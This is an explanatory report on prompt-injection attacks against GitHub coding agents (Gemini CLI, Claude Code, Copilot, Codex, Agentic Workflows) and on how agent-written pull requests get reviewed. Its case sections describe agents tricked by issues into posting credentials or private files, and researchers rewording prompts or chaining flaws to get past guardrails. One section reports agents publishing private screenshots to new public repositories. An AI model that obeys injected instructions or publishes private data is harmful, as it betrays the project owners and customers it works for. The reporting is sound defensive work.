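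One such workflow belonged to Google, which used an agent to sort issues for Gemini CLI, its coding assistant for the terminal. Aikido tested a private copy of the workflow with dummy credentials, posting an issue about a broken login button that also contained injected instructions. The agent published its Gemini key and its GitHub token in the text of the issue. The job also held an access token for Google's cloud service, and Aikido says this token could have leaked in the same way.

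Google had allowed the agent only a few commands, mostly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. These were enough for a leak because the agent could send data out by editing a public issue, which met the third of Willison's conditions. An agent that replies to strangers in public can always send data out in its replies, so its job should not have access to secrets or other sensitive data. Google fixed its workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman gives no severity score.

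Aikido says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with this weakness, but it does not name them. It also says that an attacker would need a collaborator's permissions to exploit some of the workflows it found.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's GitHub actions run for outsiders only if the project changes a default setting. When a project had made that change for Claude Code, Aikido could almost always leak a privileged GitHub token. This worked even if the workflow kept the outsider's text out of the prompt, because Claude looked up the issue itself. A project using OpenAI's Codex became vulnerable only if it also weakened a second setting. OpenAI's design was therefore safer, since a maintainer in a hurry is less likely to weaken two settings than one.

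### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on agents from three vendors in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026). He began with Anthropic's tool, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on the other two. "Comment and control" is a play on "command and control", the term for the servers from which attackers direct malware. The attacker needs no such server, because GitHub carries both the instructions to the agent and the stolen credentials back out.

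| Tool | What the attack requires | Credentials exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | A pull request that starts a workflow with access to secrets | Anthropic key and GitHub token | $100 bounty, one command blocked, a warning in the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue and comments on it | Gemini key | $1,337 bounty, extra safety instructions in the prompt |
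| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | An issue that a person assigns to the agent | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | $500 bounty, described as a known limitation of the design |

With the first two tools, the victim does not have to do anything, unlike in CamoLeak. The attacker can also choose when to attack, for example on a weekend when no maintainer is watching.

Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool critical, at 9.4 out of 10. But GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows that run on an outsider's pull request, so the attack works only on projects that have changed this default or whose outside contributors already have more access than usual. Guan notes that such projects exist but does not estimate how many. He gives no scores for the other two tools.

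Copilot cloud agent was the best protected of the three, but in Guan's test its secret scanning and firewall both failed, as did a filter meant to keep credentials away from the agent's commands. The firewall could not have stopped this leak, because the agent must be able to send its work to GitHub, where anyone can read a public pull request.

The fixes were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google's agent still had the same tools as before and that the attack on Anthropic's would still work in principle, though he had not tried to defeat Anthropic's fix completely. He recommends starting with no tools and allowing only those the task needs, because blocking one command leaves every other command that can do the same job. GitHub told him it was exploring ways to restrict access to the credentials further.

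### Flaws in the vendors' own safeguards

Cline had turned off the restriction on who could start its agent, but projects that left the restriction on could also be exposed. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that one of the two modes of Anthropic's action did not check whether a human user had started it. An attacker could therefore start the agent on projects whose maintainers had never meant to let outsiders do so.

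Anthropic used a vulnerable workflow in the action's own repository. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, an attacker could have gained full write access to it and altered the action that thousands of other projects download. A single issue could have compromised even projects that had configured everything correctly. RyotaK reported the flaw in January 2026. Anthropic fixed the main problem within four days and made further improvements through the spring, all of which are in version 1.0.94. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic paid a bounty and rated the issues 7.8 out of 10. That rating is lower than the 9.4 for Claude Code Security Review, although the possible damage was much greater.

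In June, Microsoft (2026) described another weakness in the same action. Claude could expose its workflow's secrets when it processed text from outsiders. According to trackr.live, Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands but not the one that reads files, and it fixed this in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. A project therefore needed two updates, one to the action and one to the program that the action runs.

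The broadest set of findings came from Elad Meged of Novee Security, who presented them at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He had tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own repositories. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that in all three, one part of the product marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that label to allow something more powerful than the first part had checked for.

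Meged found three flaws in Claude Code, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. The first let him run code on the runner despite 23 checks on the agent's commands. After Anthropic removed the agent's ability to run commands, he leaked secrets using its read-only tools. Finally, he got data out through a public website the agent was allowed to contact. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, lists GitHub and Anthropic credentials among those exposed. Anthropic released several patches and eventually registered the problem as CVE-2026-54316.

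Google gave the flaw in Gemini CLI the maximum severity score of 10. The program's protections failed to keep credentials away from the commands it ran, so an attacker could steal them and might then have altered software that other people download. Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unattended, even though the change broke some existing setups.

Published accounts of the Gemini flaw differ. Witts describes a failure to separate one process's secrets from another's, while PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* reports that code ran before the sandbox had started. Antunovic, in *The Gemini CLI CVSS 10 Attack*, credits a different company, Pillar Security, with finding a flaw that also scored 10 and that Google patched on 24 April. Pillar's researchers started with a single public issue and got as far as changing the main version of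 Gemini CLI. These accounts may describe several related flaws, and it is not clear which of them Novee found.

In the Codex workflow, the agent worked in two stages that shared a folder. During the first stage, an attacker could get instructions into a file that the more privileged second stage treated as coming from the project. This resembles the Copilot settings flaw of 2025, in which an agent could edit the file that controlled its own permissions. OpenAI separated the two stages in its own repository and now warns in its documentation that the file is untrusted. Underhill gives no severity score for this flaw.

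OpenAI's fix does not protect other projects that have copied the design. ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) reports that the owners of these projects have to change their own workflows, because there is no product update to install. Novee found configurations similar to those it had tested in more than 100 public repositories. According to PointGuard AI, there was no confirmed widespread exploitation when the findings came out.

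### Keeping an event-triggered agent away from anything valuable

Since no filter stops every injected instruction, the first defence is to keep secrets out of the agent's job. The web shop's agent only has to choose a label for each issue, so it does not need a token that can change anything. It can output one word. A second job, which has the token but no model, can then check that the word is on the shop's list of labels before applying it. This follows Daelman's advice to treat an agent's output as untrusted code. An attacker who fools the agent would then get the wrong label applied to an issue. The agent's job still needs a key to pay for the model, and that key is safe only if the agent has no tool that can reach it.

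The choice of tools therefore matters as well. Khan advised Cline to limit its agent to reading files and making the GitHub requests needed to sort issues. Cline went further and removed the agent. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. That is a sensible standard for an agent that strangers can start, though Meged's second attack on Claude Code shows that read-only tools can still leak whatever they can read.

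Releases need their own protection, because an attacker may get into a low-privilege job in some other way. Cline no longer uses caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, which makes each release a few minutes slower. Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate name and from a separate account, so that an attacker who stole a nightly token could not use it to publish a full release.

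Cline has replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived credentials that npm accepts only from the project's own publishing workflow. This change would have prevented the February release as it happened, because there would have been no old token to overlook. It would not stop an attacker who controlled the publishing workflow, because the workflow can request a new credential whenever it runs. In the flaw that RyotaK found, the attacker's route to write access began with this kind of request. Short-lived credentials therefore work best with a separate cache.

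Finally, a project can limit who starts the agent. This is the most effective single measure when the vendor's check works, and projects that don't need instant replies to outsiders have no reason to turn the check off. But restricting access defeats much of the purpose of an agent that sorts public bug reports. A maintainer can approve each run instead, but then she has to look at every issue, which she wanted to avoid. RyotaK's finding is also a reason not to rely on this check alone.

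### Whether the vendor or the project is responsible

Vendors tend to place the responsibility on the projects that use their tools. Anthropic told Guan that its security review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The action's documentation recommends using it only on trusted pull requests and requiring approval before workflows run for outside contributors. GitHub at first closed Guan's report on Copilot as a known issue that posed no significant risk, then reopened it after he supplied more evidence.

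The Cline case supports the vendors' position to some extent. Anthropic's action excluded outsiders by default, but Cline allowed them and let the agent run commands. Rizwan, who does not blame Anthropic, writes that this combination is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning they could run any command on the machine.

To answer this argument, Meged tested the default configurations in the vendors' own repositories, so the vendors could not blame a careless customer. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could not run their own agents safely on public issues, a volunteer with a small project is unlikely to do better. A commentary on ThreatCluster similarly criticizes AI companies for calling a flaw "expected behavior" when it is in their own product.

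Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different failures. Only the project can decide which secrets are present where the agent runs and whether its releases use a shared cache, while only the vendor can fix a faulty check on who started the agent or a sandbox that does not contain it. Anthropic honestly warns that its security reviewer should not read untrusted pull requests, but this limitation makes the tool of little help with the contributions that most need a security review.

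### Advisories that users never received

None of the three vendors published an advisory or registered a CVE for the Comment and Control flaws before the findings became public in April 2026, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). All three had paid bounties, Anthropic in November 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* also reports that users of older versions had no way to learn of the risk.

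An advisory matters because each project chooses which version of an action it runs. Many deliberately stay on a fixed version, which protects them if someone tampers with a later one. But they then depend on the vendor to tell them when their version is unsafe, and automatic scanners can warn them only about registered flaws. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users still on a vulnerable version. None of the vendors answered her questions.

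The reason for an advisory is slightly different for Copilot cloud agent, because GitHub runs it and can update it for everyone at once. Users would have had nothing to install, but an advisory could have prompted them to check old issues for hidden instructions and replace any credentials the agent had held.

Vendors may be reluctant to register prompt injection as a vulnerability because an advisory usually lists a fixed version, and a design limitation has none. That is a poor reason to stay silent, since an advisory can also list settings for users to change. Anthropic eventually registered a CVE for Meged's findings. Cline ignored Khan's report for more than five weeks but acted faster after the unauthorised release. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) shows that a public advisory appeared two days after that release, and Cline has since promised a formal process with deadlines for answering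 security reports.

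## Access across repositories: the GitLost leak

An event-triggered agent that can read private repositories and reply in public can leak private code, even if it cannot change anything and nobody steals its credentials. Noma Security, which sells security tools for AI agents, demonstrated this on GitHub Agentic Workflows in July 2026 and named the leak GitLost.

GitHub began previewing Agentic Workflows in February 2026. A team describes a task in plain English and lists the events that should start it and the actions an agent may take. A GitHub tool converts the description into a workflow. When the workflow runs, the agent, based on Claude, Copilot or another model, reads the event and decides how to respond.

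### A private file in a public comment

Noma's test workflow started when somebody assigned an issue on a public repository. The agent read the issue and could reply in a comment, and it could also read other repositories, including private ones. In *GitLost*, Levi describes posting an issue that looked like a sales executive's note after a customer meeting. The agent followed an instruction in the issue, fetched the README (a project's introductory file) from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by varying the wording.

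No company lost any code. MCP Directory's *GitLost*, which examined the files Noma left online, reports that the private file contained only a few words of test text. But the same request could have fetched any file the agent could read.

Accounts differ on who started the agent. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, while MCP Directory reports that the researchers assigned it themselves. A stranger can post an issue on a public project but normally cannot assign it. An attacker can therefore start the web shop's agent at any time if the shop assigns new issues automatically, but has to wait for the developer if she assigns them by hand, as in the Trail of Bits demonstration. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers.

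By default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only users with write access can trigger these agents' workflows. As with Copilot cloud agent, assigning an issue can pass this check even if a stranger wrote the issue.

### The permissions behind the leak

The test workflow's own permissions only allowed the agent to read code, issues and pull requests in the repository where it ran, and to add a comment. Access to the private repository came from a separate token that the researchers had created and given to the workflow, according to MCP Directory.

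According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these workflows cannot read other repositories by default. To allow this, a team has to create a personal access token, which lets a program act with the token owner's access to GitHub, and then configure the workflow to use it.

Several developers therefore objected that Noma had found a careless setup rather than a vulnerability. One compared the setup to giving an ordinary automated job access to secrets and then running it on strangers' pull requests. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it is meant to test, and that some organisations have probably set up the same thing for convenience, though it has no figures on how many.

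The critics are right that a workflow with default access could not have leaked the private file. Levi's statement that an attacker only had to open an issue at an organisation using Agentic Workflows is too broad, because the organisation must also have given its agent a token with broad access. A team could have a good reason to do that, since an agent that answers bug reports is more useful if it can check whether the fault lies in a private component. GitHub documents how to set this up. Its website also promises six layers of security that prevent agents from leaking private data, but the design cannot fully deliver on that promise when an agent has such a token.

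GitHub knew that Noma would publish its findings, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Noma had proposed adding a note to the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had neither added the note nor answered questions from The Register. Callahan's *GitLost* reports that GitHub later updated its documentation but issued no advisory, CVE or public statement. None of these accounts describes a change to the software, so a team that has given its agent a similar token should assume that the leak is still possible.

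One earlier change helps limit access across repositories. Since 11 June 2026, teams have been able to run these workflows with the token built into GitHub Actions (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). That token reaches only the repository in which the workflow runs, so a team that wants its agent to read other private repositories still needs a second credential.

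A team can also limit which repositories the agent reads with that credential. GitHub lets the team choose all repositories the token can reach, only public ones, or a list of named ones. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that omitting the setting is the same as choosing all. Either of the narrower choices could have kept the private file in Noma's test out of the agent's reach.

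### What the agent can read and who reads its replies

Levi described the problem to reporters as a mismatch between where the agent's permissions live and where its inputs come from (*GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*). The leak also depended on a mismatch between what the agent could read and who could read its output. Only members of an organisation can read its private repositories, but anyone can read a comment on a public issue. An agent with access to both can copy private text into a public comment.

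GitHub's software checked whether the agent was allowed to read the file and post a comment, and it was allowed to do both. As MCP Directory points out, the access rules controlled which repositories the agent could read and what kind of action it could take, but not whether the comment contained text from a private repository.

The web shop's developer has much the same access. She can read the company's payment code and comment on public issues, and the company relies on her not to paste the code into a comment. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), argues that this arrangement worked only as long as every reader of the code was a human employee.

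As CamoLeak also showed, read-only access does not keep code confidential. An attacker who copies a private repository may obtain customer data, descriptions of unpatched flaws or a working password.

GitHub fixed CamoLeak by turning off images in chat, but an agent that answers public issues must be able to post public comments. It is therefore safer to keep private data away from the agent, as David C's rule also requires.

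### The GitHub MCP server leak of 2025

A year earlier, Invariant Labs had produced nearly the same leak with an assistant that a user started herself. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is about GitHub's MCP server, which Willison uses as an example of the three conditions for a leak.

The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. They connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to the account and posted a malicious issue on the public repository. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The model read the issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

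The user's token had the same role as the extra token in GitLost. The MCP server used her account, as Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so the assistant could access all her private projects when she asked about one public project.

Claude Desktop asked users by default to confirm each tool call, so a careful user could have stopped the leak. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow such calls and stop watching. In GitLost, the workflow posted its comment without anyone's approval.

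Invariant Labs found no bug in the server's code and argued that GitHub could not fix the problem with a patch. It proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. An agent that had read the game's issues could not then have opened a private repository in the same session. Invariant Labs sells a tool that enforces this rule, but the rule is sound regardless of who enforces it, and it would have stopped GitLost too. The rule would also stop an assistant from comparing two of the developer's own repositories, unless she made an exception.

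### What a separate output step prevents

Agentic Workflows adds a safeguard that the 2025 setup lacked by running the agent with read-only permissions. The agent produces a request, such as a proposed comment, and a separate job carries it out if the team has allowed that type of action. GitHub calls these actions safe outputs. GitHub Next's *Security Architecture* describes this separation between the agent and the jobs with write access.

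A stranger might post an issue on the web shop's repository that gets the agent to try to delete a branch. The agent has no permission to delete anything, so it can only request the deletion, and the second job will not carry it out if the shop has allowed only comments. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) also describes a limit on how many actions a run may take, which keeps an attacker from using a single run to flood the project with comments. The design keeps GitHub credentials in a separate container, which makes them harder to steal from the machine running the agent.

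Before the second job acts, another job automatically checks the agent's output for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. MCP Directory reports that this check was active in Noma's test and let the comment through. A scanner can often recognise a password by its format, but a paragraph from a private README looks like any other, so the scanner would need information about where the text came from to catch it.

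The separate step therefore removes most of the danger that an outsider will use the agent to change the project, as long as the team permits only harmless types of output. But the agent can still use a permitted output to publish private text or give a user bad advice in the project's name. If the team also allows pull requests, an outsider may be able to influence proposed code, though someone still has to merge it.

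For public repositories, GitHub also automatically filters what the agent reads, withholding content below an "approved" level of trust. This should keep many strangers' issues away from the agent's GitHub tools. MCP Directory lists content filtering among the defences active in Noma's test but does not explain how the issue got past it. A filter based on the author's status would have let the issue through if the researchers posted it from an account with rights on the repository.

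GitHub's researchers have also described a rule that deals directly with the mismatch between reading scope and audience. In GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, software attaches secrecy labels to the agent and to the places where it can write. The agent may write somewhere only if that place has every secrecy label the agent has:

*labels of the agent ⊆ labels of the destination*

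Suppose the payment code has the label "payments". An agent that is allowed to read the code gets the same label. A public issue has no secrecy labels, so the rule forbids the agent from commenting there, whatever the comment contains. The agent could still write in the payment repository. The rule is much stronger than a scan of the comment because it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

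The rule works only if the settings enforce it. According to MCP Directory, the output step in Noma's test accepted content regardless of its label. A strict setting would have blocked the leak, but also harmless answers from an agent that had access to private code.

### Copilot automations

Copilot automations start Copilot cloud agent in response to events. By default, they ignore events from users without write access. The owner of an automation chooses which tools the agent may use. If the owner leaves out every tool that can publish text, the agent has no direct way to reply to a stranger.

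Microsoft's training page *Execution context and boundaries* confirms that the agent also cannot access other repositories unless someone explicitly grants it access. With these defaults, an automation on the web shop's public repository could not repeat GitLost.

The owner can undo each of these protections. An automation that sorts public bug reports is of little use unless outsiders can trigger it, so she has a reason to let them. She may also give it access to private repositories to improve its answers and a comment tool to post them. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they recreate the conditions for GitLost.

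A maintainer who keeps the default setting for who can start the agent may still start an automation that reads a stranger's issue, as in the Trail of Bits demonstration. Narrow read access limits the damage if this happens.

### One public repository and forty private ones

The agent's token mainly determines how much a successful injection can expose. Suppose the web shop's company has one public repository, for the shop, and 40 private ones. The developer's team works on the shop and eight of the private repositories. An agent answers issues on the shop's repository and can post public comments.

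Suppose also that each private repository has a 10% chance of containing a working password or key, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* private repositories contains a working password or key is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| The token covers | Repositories the agent can read | Private repositories exposed | Chance of at least one working credential in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shop's repository | 1 | 0 | 0% |
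| The team's repositories | 9 | 8 | 57% |
| The whole organisation | 41 | 40 | 99% |

The 10% is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. At that rate, a team token gives an attacker a better than even chance of reaching a credential, even though it leaves out 32 of the 40 private repositories. That credential may open systems that the agent's own token does not.

The table shows what an attacker can reach, not how much one reply can leak. Noma's workflow could post one comment per run, so an attacker would get selected files rather than 40 complete projects, but could open another issue to ask for more. Noma's issue also named the target private repository, and a real outsider might not know any repository names. Not knowing the names is weak protection, since employees often mention internal projects in public and the agent may have tools for searching code.

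A narrow token also limits the damage when filters fail. If a filter stops each injection attempt with an independent probability of 95%, an attacker who files 14 malicious issues has a 51% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴). That would put 40 private repositories at risk if the agent's token covered the whole organisation, but a token for the shop alone would let the attacker extract only code that is already public.

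The number of exposed repositories also depends on the type of token. A token can do no more than its owner, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, but a senior engineer may have access to nearly everything. GitHub warns that an older, "classic" token covers all repositories in the organisations its owner has access to, as well as her personal ones. If an engineer with five private repositories of her own created one for the shop's agent, the number exposed would rise from 40 to 45. Newer tokens can be limited to selected repositories. For workflows that need access across an organisation, GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends credentials from a GitHub App, a registered integration with its own permissions, because they are easier to limit and GitHub replaces them automatically.

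The shop could also split the work between two agents. One would answer the public using only the shop's repository. The other would investigate faults in private code and report to a private repository, where the developer could read its findings and write the public answer herself. The second agent might still follow an instruction in a stranger's bug report, but its reply would go to people who already have access to the code.

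### Agents that published private screenshots without an attack

An agent that can read widely and post publicly can also leak data when nobody is trying to trick it. In September 2026, researchers at Glow Labs reported that coding agents and related tools had left more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026). The images came from developers at over 300 organisations and included customer billing records and unreleased features.

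The developers had asked their agents to prove that a user interface change worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through the browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some of them put the screenshots in a public repository. When Glow Labs repeated the task with Claude Code and Opus 5, the agent created a new public repository for the images because it could not attach them to the private project.

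Limiting which repositories the agent could read would not have prevented the leak, because the agent needed the private project to do its work. The developer's credentials also let it create a public place to write. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames. At one manufacturer, the security team missed the leak because the agent had run on an employee's laptop and published outside the company's GitHub organisation. A company therefore has to control both what an agent can read and where it can publish, including in accounts the company does not manage.

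## Reviewing pull requests written by agents

Limiting what an agent can read and where it can publish protects a company's data, but it does not make the agent's code safer. Someone still has to catch bad changes before the project merges them. Coding agents make that harder because there is much more code to review, and fewer people may have read it before it reaches a reviewer.

### One reader instead of two

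With inline completion, the web shop's developer accepts each suggested line before a colleague reads it in her pull request. She may read hastily, as the completion experiments showed, but two people have a chance to spot a flaw. If she assigns the login bug to a coding agent, her colleague may be the first person to read any of the code. GitHub doesn't let whoever asked the agent for a change give the required approval, so somebody else must approve it, but the rule doesn't make the requester read the change too.

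Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the shop receives 100 pull requests a month, 10 of them contain a security flaw, and each reader independently misses 60% of flaws. Two readers would then both miss 36% of flaws (0.6 × 0.6). Now suppose agents double the number of pull requests, and the reviewer, with half as much time for each, misses 75% of flaws.

| Situation | Flawed pull requests | Chance that a flaw gets through | Flaws merged per month |
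|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 10 | 36% | 3.6 |
| One reader | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| One reader, twice the pull requests | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| One hurried reader, twice the pull requests | 20 | 75% | 15 |

The table probably overstates the value of a second reader, since an author and her colleague may both check only that the code works. The number of merged flaws in the example more than quadruples even though the table uses the same rate of flaws for agents and people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) gives some support for using the same rate. It compared agents' pull requests with people's and found no type of vulnerability that was more common in the agents' code overall, and passwords and keys written into the code were less common.

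### How maintainers treat agents' security work

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. All the projects had at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks from GitHub users and a rough sign of popularity.

To find security-related pull requests, the researchers searched titles and descriptions for words such as "vulnerability", "password" and "injection", and found 2,598 candidates. Two of them then checked these by hand and kept those whose main purpose was to prevent, detect or fix a security problem. The two agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 335 that both labelled. About half the candidates were false alarms, often because words like "token" and "patch" have other meanings in programming. The remaining 1,293 made up 3.85% of all the pull requests.

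Of these security pull requests, 554 added or extended a security feature such as access control, 506 fixed a vulnerability, 134 changed security settings or dealt with compliance, and 113 updated a dependency (a few fell into two categories). As supporting work, the agents restructured code in 957 of the pull requests and added tests in 755. Copilot usually worked from an issue, with 81.2% of its security pull requests linked to one, compared with 2.4% for OpenAI's Codex. The author of an issue, who may be an outsider, could therefore influence much of Copilot's security work.

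Maintainers merged 61.5% of the security pull requests that reached a decision, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The median security pull request stayed open for 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours (less than seven minutes) for the others. Security pull requests also drew more comments, an average of 2.5 compared with 1.0.

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that people examine agents' code more closely when it affects security. Their breakdown by agent suggests a smaller effect than the totals do:

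| Agent | Security merged | Other merged | Median hours open, security | Median hours open, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.13 | 1.71 |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.76 | 7.68 |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.32 | 12.87 |
| All five | 61.5% | 77.3% | 3.92 | 0.11 |

Codex opened about two thirds of all the pull requests but less than a quarter of the security ones, and maintainers merged most of its work within minutes, whether or not it concerned security. Codex therefore raises the merge rate and shortens the waiting time mainly for non-security pull requests. For each agent separately, the merge rates for security and non-security pull requests differ by less than six percentage points, except for Claude Code, which had only 67 security pull requests. Security changes stayed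 open longer for all five agents, so maintainers do appear to take some extra care with them.

Size also explains much of the gap. The researchers used the length of a pull request's description as a rough measure of its size. Maintainers merged security pull requests with short and medium descriptions about as often as others of similar length. When descriptions were longer than 69 words, as they were for three quarters of the security pull requests, maintainers merged 53.4% of security pull requests and 60.2% of others. Maintainers of the same projects merged 79.2% of security pull requests written by people, a much higher share than of those written by agents, but this comparison does not account for size.

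The study cannot show whether the merged code was secure, because a maintainer may reject a sound fix for being too long or merge a bad one because it looks tidy. The waiting times are also hard to interpret. Half of Codex's ordinary pull requests closed within about a minute, which is too little time to read a substantial change, but the developer who started Codex could have read its work before the pull request opened. One project supplied 8,913 pull requests, more than a quarter of the total, so that project's practices strongly affect the averages.

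The keyword search also misses changes that affect security but don't mention it. The pull request with the Trail of Bits backdoor appeared only to add two languages. It would probably have counted as an ordinary pull request, and half of those closed within seven minutes.

### Pull requests that nobody else reviews

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had produced with AI received no review or comment from anyone other than their author.

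*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied a riskier kind of pull request, one that changes both an application and the files that build or deploy it. Those files include workflows, which can access secrets the agent never had. In June and July 2025, between 43.1% and 56.2% of such pull requests by agents, depending on the dataset, were merged without outside review. Half of these were merged in less than 31 minutes. About 73% of people's pull requests of the same kind received a review. Even when the contributor had no write access, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for an agent's pull request than for a person's.

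The agents' pull requests that did get a review waited much longer, with a median of 15.59 hours in one dataset and 49.80 in the other. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but that those of four of the five agents also received more comments. The split between reviewed and unreviewed pull requests may explain this result, since many may merge quickly while a minority get a long discussion.

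*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific AI users may account for it. But the number of review comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those without detectable AI use, so reviewers may be paying less attention to human-written code as well.

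Some unreviewed changes introduce new security problems. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined 322 merged pull requests in which agents restructured Python code. A security scanner reported findings in 49. All 49 removed at least one existing problem, but 27 also added a new one. The researchers also found pull requests that were merged without any visible security check or discussion. Most of the scanner's findings were risky coding practices rather than serious vulnerabilities.

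### A company that doubled its pull requests

Data from public projects doesn't show how a company copes when its own engineers double their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

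By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. About 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 to 61 changed lines.

The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

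This resembles the last row of the invented table, in which doubling the work also makes the reviewer less thorough. However, a reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code carefully, and He and colleagues did not measure how many flaws reviewers missed. They also found that, after adjusting for size, an AI-written pull request was as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests that month. People were reviewing a smaller share of all pull requests, whether or not AI wrote them.

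The usual measures of quality stayed fairly steady. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change also fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If AI had often broken the product, there would probably have been more reverts and fixes.

### Why steady revert rates do not settle the security question

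Developers revert a change after someone notices it causing trouble. If the web shop's new login form rejects valid passwords, customers complain within the hour. But a login query open to SQL injection works for every ordinary customer, so nobody has a reason to revert it until a researcher or an attacker finds the flaw. That can take years, and the study's data end only ten months after the company set its target. Developers can also fix a vulnerability with a new change instead of a revert.

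The total number of problems can grow even when the rate per pull request stays steady. If one pull request in a hundred contains a vulnerability and the company opens 3.1 times as many pull requests, it produces 3.1 times as many vulnerabilities. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but the number of other pull requests rose faster.

He et al. acknowledge that measuring merges, reverts and quick fixes does not capture defects, incidents or maintenance problems. They reasonably treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Finding out whether the code became less secure would require checking samples from before and after the change for vulnerabilities.

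### Flaws that agents copy from existing code

A vulnerability that gets through review can lead to others, because agents use existing code as a model for new code. Sun and colleagues tested this in two ways, changing only the security of the surrounding code.

In the first experiment, which had 96 tasks, agents wrote a new server application in a repository that already held up to five others. The new application did not depend on the existing ones. The researchers then ran real attacks against the new applications. Compared with having no existing applications in the repository, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. This shows that agents copy good patterns as well as bad ones.

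The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code where a known memory flaw had once occurred and asked an agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version of each pair but not in the other. The average share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code had the check and 42% of the time when it didn't. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models tested, also did worse when the similar code lacked the check.

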